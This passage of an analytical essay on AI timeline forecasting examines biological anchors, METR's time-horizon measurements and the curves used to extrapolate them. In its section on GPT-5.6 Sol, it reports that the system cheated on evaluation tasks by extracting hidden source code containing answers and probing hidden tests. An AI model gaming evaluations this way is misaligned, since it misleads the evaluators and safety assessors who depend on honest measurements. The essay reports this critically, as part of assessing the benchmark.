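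*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* tests how much this matters by keeping the anchors and changing only the other inputs, using estimates from superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) who had taken part in a tournament on existential risk. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared with 50% by 2052 with her own. When asked directly, the same superforecasters put the chance by 2070 at 3.75%, so most of their disagreement with Cotra came from something other than these inputs.

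Other forecasting models can share the premise without using biology. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* derives the requirement from scaling laws but, like Cotra's model, combines it with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. If the two models agreed on a date, that would do little to confirm those projections.

### The revision of 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives a lower bar for what the AI must be able to do as the most important reason. She had imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because systems that did this could help build more capable ones. It also seemed that models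 could learn programming from short pieces of experience, which favoured the short-horizon anchor.

She also corrected the price of computation, an input that all the anchors shared, because a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. She added that spending and research might speed up as AI became more profitable, which her fixed trends could not represent.

The Chinchilla result had the opposite effect. Her formula had training data growing as *P*^0.8, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should grow in proportion to *P*. Since she had fixed the system's size by comparison with the brain, needing more data meant more computation and a later date. One reader objected that a better training recipe can only bring the date forward. Another replied that this would be right if the forecast fixed a target loss and let the size vary. The same result can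 therefore move a forecast in either direction, depending on which variable the model holds constant.

### The input that was wrong

The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the error to algorithmic efficiency. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared a later version of the model with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but measured growth was about 200%, a tripling. Her projections of spending and hardware prices were fairly close. Effective computation, the product *S* × *Q* × *G*, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the older models' projections. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of that gap.

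Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency growing by about 70% a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but could not do so for transformative AI. Using the study's figure unchanged would have made up less than half of the shortfall. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task.

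To see how the error spreads, suppose effective computation started at 10²³ operations in 2020, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3, and grew at a constant rate until it reached each anchor's median.

| Anchor | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
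| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's dates were later than those in the middle column because she expected growth to slow, but the table still shows why six anchors gave so little protection. Going from the medium to the long horizon raises the requirement more than 3,000-fold but adds only six years at the slower rate. Correcting the growth rate takes about ten years off the medium-horizon date and 15 off the evolution date. Astral Codex Ten reports that dropping every anchor except the brain-sized system with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, since the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

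The measured growth rate is itself uncertain. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at about fourfold a year, based on a handful of comparisons within one family of AI systems that gave values from about 1 to 10. A wrong input also does not prove that the forecast date is wrong. Transformative AI has not arrived, so Astral Codex Ten judges the 2050s against current forecasts. With Epoch AI's numbers, the later version of Cotra's model gives 2030, and Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computation now centre on the 2030s. These forecasts still assume that computation is the binding requirement, so they cannot confirm it.

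### The anchors and actual training runs

Google's PaLM, released in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If physical computation has grown since GPT-3 at the rate in Crox's comparison, 3.6-fold a year, the largest run of 2026 would use about 2 × 10²⁶. That is about one-fiftieth of the lifetime anchor, the lowest of the six.

But Cotra stated the anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for six years, the 2026 run would be equivalent to about 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms. This is more than ten times the lifetime median and about a seventieth of the short-horizon median. The world economy is not growing at 30% a year, which counts against the lifetime anchor, though that anchor's distribution has a long upper tail and Cotra gave the anchor only 5% weight.

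Astral Codex Ten also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. That argument equates METR's time horizon with Cotra's effective horizon. But a system could learn from short pieces of experience and still manage long tasks, which Cotra had come to think more likely in 2022.

### Is it an upper bound?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that evolution and AI researchers search for intelligence so differently that the resources evolution used reveal little about what researchers will need. He also expected new methods that nobody could model as a steady gain in efficiency. If current methods would not produce AGI until the 2050s, he thought people would probably find better ones before then. Alexander (2022), in *Bio Anchors*, paraphrases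 him as saying that someone will publish another biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away two years before the end of the world.

So far, the faster progress has come mostly from scaling and refining existing methods, so Yudkowsky's argument for a date before 2050 has held up better than his reason for distrusting measured trends.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how developers will build transformative AI. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that training one enormous system with 2020 methods is an unusually brute-force route. The year it becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper bound on when transformative AI arrives, since any better route would only bring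 the date forward.

This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's point about new methods. It also fits the retrospectives, since faster efficiency gains loosen an upper bound without making it false. It is a weaker answer to Jennifer Lin's 2022 review of the report. She doubted that existing architectures would scale to AGI, and argued that nobody knows how to specify a set of architectures that contains a suitable one and is practical to search. If she is right, even 10⁴¹ operations might not be enough, and the evolution anchor is not an upper bound. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that this anchor counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but may omit the computation needed to simulate the world they evolved in. One reply was that simple games might be enough if played for an enormously long time.

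The reply also does not match how Cotra used her results. She wrote in 2022 that the model's probabilities had been roughly close to her overall view in 2020, so she had used them as a forecast. For a government deciding how urgently to prepare, the most important number was probably the 10% chance by 2031, but an upper bound does not show how early the technology might arrive. Even the upper bound depends on *S*, *Q* and *G* continuing to grow. Cotra did not model outside events that could halt AI research, and with the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 65% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by 2070.

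## Measuring the time horizon: how the number depends on the statistical model

Biological anchors require a guess about how much computation general intelligence takes. The time horizon avoids that guess, because METR tests what AI systems can do and expresses the result in hours of human work. The horizon is an estimate that METR gets by fitting a curve to passes and failures on a set of tasks, though forecasters tend to treat it as data because it is based on tests. A different curve or a different set of tasks gives a different horizon for the same AI system.

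### From attempts to a horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person a few seconds, 157 are software tasks that take from about a minute to 30 hours, and five are machine-learning research problems that take at least a working day. The tasks fall into 79 families of similar problems, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a failure.

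METR measures the length of a task by paying skilled professionals to do it, timing them, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

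Each AI system then attempts every task several times, typically eight. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p(t)* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Tasks from large families get less weight, so that 20 variants of one problem do not dominate the fit. Solving for the length at which the system succeeds 80% of the time gives

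$$h_{80} = h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is about 12 hours, and a slope of about 0.6 matches METR's results. The 80% horizon is then 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. The same curve gives a 66% chance of success on a four-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour task, though no task in the suite is that long. If the slope were 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours, and the 50% horizon would still be 12 hours.

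Even for tasks whose length equals a model's 50% horizon, the chance of success on an individual task can be far from 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

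### The slope and the shape of the curve

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the slope. The fitting program had included a regularization term that pulled *β* towards zero and made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong AI system, most tasks in the suite are shorter than its horizon, so the data mainly fix the upper part of the curve. A shallower curve then reaches 50% at a longer task length, which exaggerates the horizon. Removing the term lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier systems' horizons less.

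Alexander Barry explained the mistake in a note for METR and tested the effect of other defensible choices. In one experiment, he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. Oddly, this lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems sometimes fail them. The fit penalises each outcome by −ln of the probability the curve gave it. A failure given a 0.1% chance therefore adds a penalty of 6.9, ten times as much as a failure at even odds. The program reduces this penalty by flattening the whole curve, so a few careless errors on one-minute tasks can add hours to the estimated horizon.

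Barry tried 11 alternative statistical models. Some allowed for occasional failures on trivial tasks, some used curves with thicker tails, and others assumed almost nothing about the curve's shape and averaged success rates over tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the estimated horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. The alternatives mostly gave shorter 50% horizons and longer 80% ones. Opus 4.6 was more sensitive to the choice of model than other AI systems because its horizon was closest to the longest tasks in the suite, which left few longer tasks to constrain the curve.

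He also tested how well each curve predicts by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI system did best on both of his error measures. Estimating a separate slope for each system, as METR does, apparently adds more noise than information. Using a shared slope changes the estimate for Opus 4.6 considerably, putting its time horizon at a little over eight hours. Several other curves predicted almost as well, so the test favors the shared slope but doesn't rule out the others.

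### Which tasks, and how long they really are

Some of METR's tasks are public, so an AI system might have seen them in training. Barry recalculated the horizons with private tasks only. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from the five public research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5's success rates ranged from 0% to 50%, and Opus 4.6's from 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the problems, and Barry suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

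METR's change of task suite in January 2026 also shifted its time-horizon estimates for the same AI systems. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Barry concludes that the selection of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading AI systems of 2025 had their horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because its failures on all six tasks between two and four hours lowered the fitted curve. The post also warns that companies could raise their models' horizons by training on the published topics, deliberately or not. A commenter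 on the post points out that Opus 4.5 scored 75% on the suite and GPT-5 scored 70%, a gap that became roughly a doubling when the scores were converted to hours.

The measured task lengths are also uncertain. According to Barry, 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its measured length is too high. This inflates an AI system's 50% horizon when it is close to the length of those tasks. The 80% horizon is instead underestimated, because it is more sensitive to hard tasks that METR has listed as shorter than they are.

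Barry estimated the size of the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6 alongside the results of his other choices. The approximate values come from reversing the percentage adjustments he published.

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
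| Shared slope, all tasks | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| METR's curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| METR's curve, all tasks, adjusted for noisy lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| METR's curve, private tasks only, adjusted for noisy lengths | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The noise adjustment is the least certain of these. Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. When he added as much noise as the data probably already contain, the 50% horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. A cruder check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10–15%. Most of the alternative estimates still lie within METR's published intervals.

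A forecaster who extrapolates from 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours needs slightly more than one extra doubling, which delays the forecast date by five to eight months at the growth rates usually assumed. This delay assumes that the growth rate stays the same, but correcting for noise in the task lengths would also lower the apparent growth rate, because it would reduce the newest 50% horizons and barely change those from before Opus 4.5.

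### Does ten times longer mean equally harder?

All of METR's curves treat each doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption in October 2026 on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their simpler model is

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The left side is the log odds that AI system *j* succeeds, and *α_j* is its ability. The function *f*, which is the same for every system, converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. METR's approach amounts to making *f* a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces, and required only that the curve never fall as tasks get longer.

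The second model draws on item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. It gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long the task takes humans, the task's family and the task itself. It also accounts for the fact that an AI system's repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task should have been all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

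The fitted *f* was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases that look identical on METR's chart. The flat stretch may arise because METR's human testers spent 25–75% of their time on short tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, though Nguyen and Fithian do not test this explanation. Two tasks could then take humans different amounts of time without differing much in difficulty for AI.

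To test the models on unseen data, they split the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions on four measures of accuracy, each under three ways of weighting the tasks. Both new models beat the baseline, the shared-slope curve that had done best in Barry's test, on all 12 scores. But much of the gain came from AI systems with horizons of 2–15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems the three curves nearly coincide, so the new models change the estimated horizons at the present frontier only slightly.

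The abilities *α_j* from the second model, rescaled to fit on the same chart, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than that model's own time horizons did. METR's number may therefore be a good measure of general ability on this suite but a less reliable measure of hours. This matters most for long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relationship should continue past the lengths already tested, and a check that assumes a straight line would not detect a new flat or steep stretch.

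### Which task does the AI system complete 80% of the time?

Tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty, so "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean two things. Suppose one-hour tasks are easy, medium or hard in equal numbers, and an AI system succeeds in 99% of attempts at the easy ones, 80% at the medium ones and 20% at the hard ones. It succeeds 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task, so its typical 80% horizon is one hour. It succeeds only 66% of the time on a one-hour task drawn at random, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones can raise it. Its 80% horizon for randomly drawn tasks, called the marginal 80% horizon, must therefore be shorter than an hour.

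The two definitions agree at 50% if difficulty is spread symmetrically. For example, success rates of 90%, 50% and 10% average to 50%. At higher levels of reliability the definitions differ, and the difference grows with the spread in difficulty.

Someone who gives an AI system tasks without knowing which will be hard needs the marginal horizon. METR's figure is closer to this horizon, since its curve pools the results of all tasks near a given length. Nguyen and Fithian also define the horizon this way, and compute it by averaging over the spread in difficulty. Estimating each task's difficulty but then using the 80% point for an average task will give a longer horizon from the same data. The marginal horizon can be too short, though, because errors in the human completion times look like extra variation in difficulty.

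Thomas Kwa, one of the main authors of the original study, describes a further weakness of METR's 80% horizon in his note for METR on its limitations. The curve fitted to each AI system has only two adjustable numbers, so its upper and lower ends cannot move separately. A system that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon even if it has become no worse at anything. Many real uses would call for a 99% horizon, but measuring one is not feasible. Kwa estimates that it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

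### GPT-5.6 Sol and the end of the suite

Since May 2026, METR has warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on the 1.1 suite. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the following month, the scoring affected the estimated time horizon more than any choice of curve did. The system cheated more often than any other public system METR had tested with the same software setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and on others it submitted work designed to reveal the hidden tests.

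| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the system could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved them all. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

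METR considers none of the three values robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-run trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable basis for a safety assessment, but a forecaster could not then use the judgement as evidence for the trend.

Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November 2026, so time horizons above the previous suite's 30-hour limit, such as the working week that Faisal relays, should depend less on extrapolating the curve. But the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America, and errors in estimated lengths were already a large source of uncertainty in the old suite. Nguyen and Fithian's warning about the shape of *f* also applies to the new range.

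### Are the tasks too artificial?

Better statistics cannot fix a poor choice of tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace skilled workers. The tasks involve no other people, rarely penalize a single mistake and take place in settings that hardly change. METR had scored its original tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work hard, and no AI system succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. That result is from early 2025 and is weak evidence about present systems, but the tasks are still artificial.

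Witkin also criticizes the human completion times. METR had about three successful times per task, from people recruited largely through its staff's professional networks and paid by the hour. The hourly pay is probably the weaker objection, since METR also paid bonuses for speed, though the largest went only to the fastest person on each task. A more serious problem is that engineers who maintained METR's own code finished tasks on it 5 to 18 times as fast as the recruited testers.

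METR accepts the substance of this. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. Kwa's list of limitations goes further than Witkin in places. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. On another benchmark, made up of freelance programming tasks, a task's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but price did not predict whether AI could do the task. Some of the errors Kwa lists would make the horizons too short. For example, METR ignores failed human attempts, and counting them would increase the measured task times.

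If every human time were too long by the same factor, the horizons would be too long but would grow at the same rate. Witkin replies that the factor probably varies, because expertise is likely to save more time on long tasks than on short ones. Kwa reports a METR colleague's similar worry that a shared error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025. Witkin and METR largely agree on this point, and only more measurements of human times on long tasks would settle it.

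Witkin's charge that public solutions inflated the results has less support. Barry compared private and public tasks and found little difference for most AI systems, though the comparison used the later suite. The claim that the number measures almost nothing is also wrong, because Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well across METR's software tasks as a whole, despite the flat stretch. They cite other researchers who found a much weaker link for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant work, so a horizon measured on software is a poor guide to those areas.

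Even within AI research, success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% that involve launching them and 25% that involve writing code to run finished systems for users. AI systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the judgement tasks in METR's November update.

Very long horizons are also hard to define. Kwa asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole three-year job alone. When he wrote, METR's suite had no tasks with repeated human feedback, so its data could not distinguish between the two.

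## Extrapolating the time horizon: curves that agree on the past and part in the future

Even with perfect measurements of every AI system's time horizon, a forecaster would still have to choose which systems to include in the trend and what shape of curve to extend beyond the newest system. The record is too short to settle either choice, and together the two choices can change a forecast by years.

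### Which years to include

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a different doubling time for each starting year. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours when Anthropic released it in February 2026, and reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings.

| Trend fitted to systems released | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 167 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 |
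| since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | June 2027 |
| since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |

METR's 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which would put the date between March and October 2027. The interval does not account for uncertainty about which years of data are relevant, and both of the other doubling times fall outside it.

The doubling times also predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. Lowering the newest horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, out of roughly six since 2024. The 89-day doubling time would become about 94 days, which would delay the January 2027 date by less than three weeks. The 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

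A short window reflects how developers build AI systems now, but it contains few systems. Kwa and colleagues suspected in 2025 that growth had sped up the year before. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* says this suspicion rested on six data points and treats the January 2026 update as confirmation. It still expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computation. A company that spends 1% of its computation on reinforcement learning can increase it tenfold within the same budget, but one that spends half can at most double it. If that is right, the 89-day trend fits the past two years well but would overestimate growth over the next two.

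The choice of tasks also affects the growth rate. On METR's older suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131, which would delay a horizon of one working month from June to October 2027. After adding 73 new tasks, METR described the trend as somewhat sensitive to task composition. In 2025, its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* had reported that the date of a one-month horizon did not seem especially sensitive to the choice of tasks or AI systems. METR had tested this with 10,000 random perturbations of its data for each source of uncertainty, but perturbing the old data could not show the effect of adding new tasks.

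### Four shapes for the same data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss varied only the shape of the curve that relates AI systems' ability to their release date. Like Nguyen and Fithian, he estimated each system's ability with item-response theory. He used results on the 1.1 suite for systems up to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025.

A linear curve for ability means the horizon grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. A quadratic curve makes growth superexponential, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. A power law allows either faster or slower growth than exponential, and a saturating curve levels off. Moss calculated when each curve would reach a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. He associates the 125-year horizon, a threshold for automated coding, with the AI Futures Project.

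| Curve for ability | One month: mean date | 95% interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
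| Saturating | almost never | | almost never | |

Moss appears to count a month as a calendar month of about 720 hours. His linear fit has a doubling time of 4.3 months and reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, which implies a horizon of about three and a half hours in December 2025. That is broadly in line with METR's measurements, whereas a 167-hour month would imply less than one hour. On the same curve, AI systems would reach 167 hours about nine months earlier, around the end of 2027.

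Moss compared the four fits with a leave-one-out score, which measures how well a forecasting model predicts each result from all the others. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, and the predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate. These similar scores are weaker evidence of a tie than they seem, because the score had little chance of separating the four curves. Moss let each AI system's ability deviate from the curve, since systems released on the same day are not equally capable. When one result is left out, the system's many other results are still enough to estimate its ability, whatever the curve's shape. The score also does not test predictions about systems that nobody has built yet.

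### Why the prior decides

A prior is the probability that a forecaster gives a curve before looking at the data. Bayes' rule shows how the data should change it:

$$\frac{P(\text{quadratic}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{linear}\mid\text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{quadratic})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{linear})} \times \frac{P(\text{quadratic})}{P(\text{linear})}$$

If both curves explain the data about equally well, the first factor on the right is close to 1, and the forecaster ends up with roughly the same odds as before. Someone who starts with even odds on Moss's linear and quadratic curves gets an average date of spring 2031 for the 125-year horizon, while someone who starts with 90% on the linear curve gets spring 2032 from the same data.

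Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a particular date. His estimate of that date barely moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

When the power law could represent growth either slower or faster than exponential, the fit favoured faster, or superexponential, growth. But Moss's main analysis left out the oldest AI systems, and after Kwa alerted him to the missing data, he added an analysis that included them. The scores then differed by at most about 3 points, and the record had a visible kink that a single smooth curve fit poorly. Some of the apparent superexponential growth may therefore be one change of pace rather than a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

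Forecasters who favour superexponential growth do not claim to have inferred it from past data. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* records a dispute over whether METR's measurements justify giving a superexponential fit more than about 5% weight. Forecasters who had originally given exponential and superexponential growth equal weight mostly agreed with Hilton about how much the past data show, but replied that their main reasons were conceptual.

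*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines an AI system's horizon as the longest task at which it is still more reliable than METR's human testers, instead of using a fixed success rate. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. People also fail at long tasks, so once an AI system beats them at every length, its human-relative horizon is infinite, while its 50% horizon would still be finite. Rapid growth in the human-relative measure is therefore poor evidence that METR's own series is about to rise sharply, though the human-relative measure may be closer to what people mean when they ask when AI will match them.

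The required reliability also affects Moss's dates. For 80% success on a randomly chosen one-month task, his mean dates are October 2030 on the linear curve and January 2029 on the quadratic one. For a task of typical difficulty, they are 20 and 11 months earlier, respectively. Moss's 80% horizons were far shorter than those from a similar analysis by a statistician who works with METR, which were about twice METR's published ones. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. If so, the dates for a randomly chosen task are too late.

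### Comparing errors on the same scale

A curve can also look better than its rivals because of how someone fitted it. In 2025 a forum user called Valentin2026 reported in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* that a hyperbola fitted the horizons better than an exponential. The hyperbola was

$$H = \frac{A}{(t_1 - t)^q}$$

which becomes infinite at time *t₁*. With *q* at 2, its total squared error was 0.21, against 1.29 for the exponential.

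Another user, gjm, found the mistake in the published code. Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors on the original scale. Fitting to logarithms penalizes percentage errors, so it can leave large absolute errors on the newest, longest horizons. When gjm fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also did better when both were fitted to logarithms. Valentin2026 accepted the correction.

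As gjm stressed, the exponential's win did not settle how the time horizon will grow. A double exponential, which grows much faster later on, had almost the same error as the exponential, and a sigmoid, which flattens out, had a lower error.

### The sigmoid of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made the case for a sigmoid. They took 15 AI systems that METR had counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted

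$$h(t) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-(\delta_1 t + \delta_2)}}$$

The horizon *h* grows almost exponentially at first, then flattens towards a ceiling, *γ*. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where *h* is half of *γ*. Ge and colleagues put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months in the past.

They also proposed a reason for a plateau. In their second forecasting model, the horizon is a product of two abilities:

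$$h(t) = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,[1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)]$$

Here *b* is the ability of the base system, which comes largely from pretraining, and *r* is what it gains from training to reason step by step. If both follow sigmoids, reasoning can take over as the source of growth when the base flattens. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the base and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of such sigmoids, with evenly spaced inflection points, first grows exponentially, then slows as each component matures, and levels off after the last inflection.

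Judging by their error table, the sigmoid seems to fit far better than the other trends. The errors must be in squared minutes, since none of the horizons exceeds three hours. The third column gives the number of parameters in each trend.

| Forecasting model | Fitted to | Adjustable numbers | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | horizons in minutes | 3 | 27 |
| Product of sigmoids | passes and failures | 6 | 204 |
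| METR's exponential | logarithms of horizons | 2 | 340 |
| Product of flexible splines | passes and failures | 14 | 512 |
| Product of exponentials | passes and failures | 6 | 2,875 |

This is the same problem gjm found. The single sigmoid is the only curve that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising the error reported in the table. That error also depends almost entirely on the newest systems. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300 to the squared error, while missing GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by a factor of two adds only 29. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 miss would be much larger than the other.

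The last row shows that the table is little help in judging the shape of the curve. The product of exponentials approaches METR's exponential as its reasoning term approaches zero, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. Its error is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to a different target.

The five were also not tested on any system left out of their fitting data. An extra adjustable number nearly always lowers the error on that data, and the splines had 14 such numbers for 15 AI systems, although their priors limited how freely these could vary. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all this, call the comparison unfair, and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

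METR avoids logistic curves because small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. This happens because a logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls by the fraction *h/γ*, where *h* is the current horizon and *γ* is the ceiling. With a horizon of 12 hours and a ceiling of 240 (six working weeks), growth would have slowed by only 5%. A doubling time of 131 days would have lengthened to 138, well inside METR's interval of 107 to 161, so the curve would look the same as one with no ceiling. Ge and colleagues could estimate a ceiling only because their curve had already passed its midpoint.

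### Testing the ceiling

The inflection date lets us estimate that ceiling. On the suite they used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. The fitted curve should therefore have been near 100 minutes at its inflection in early June, which puts the ceiling at about twice that, or 200 minutes.

METR had already published a higher value in December 2025, when it estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same suite, though the interval ran from 110 to 1,268. Later in February 2026 it added Opus 4.6, with a corrected estimate of about 12 hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, nearly five times the ceiling.

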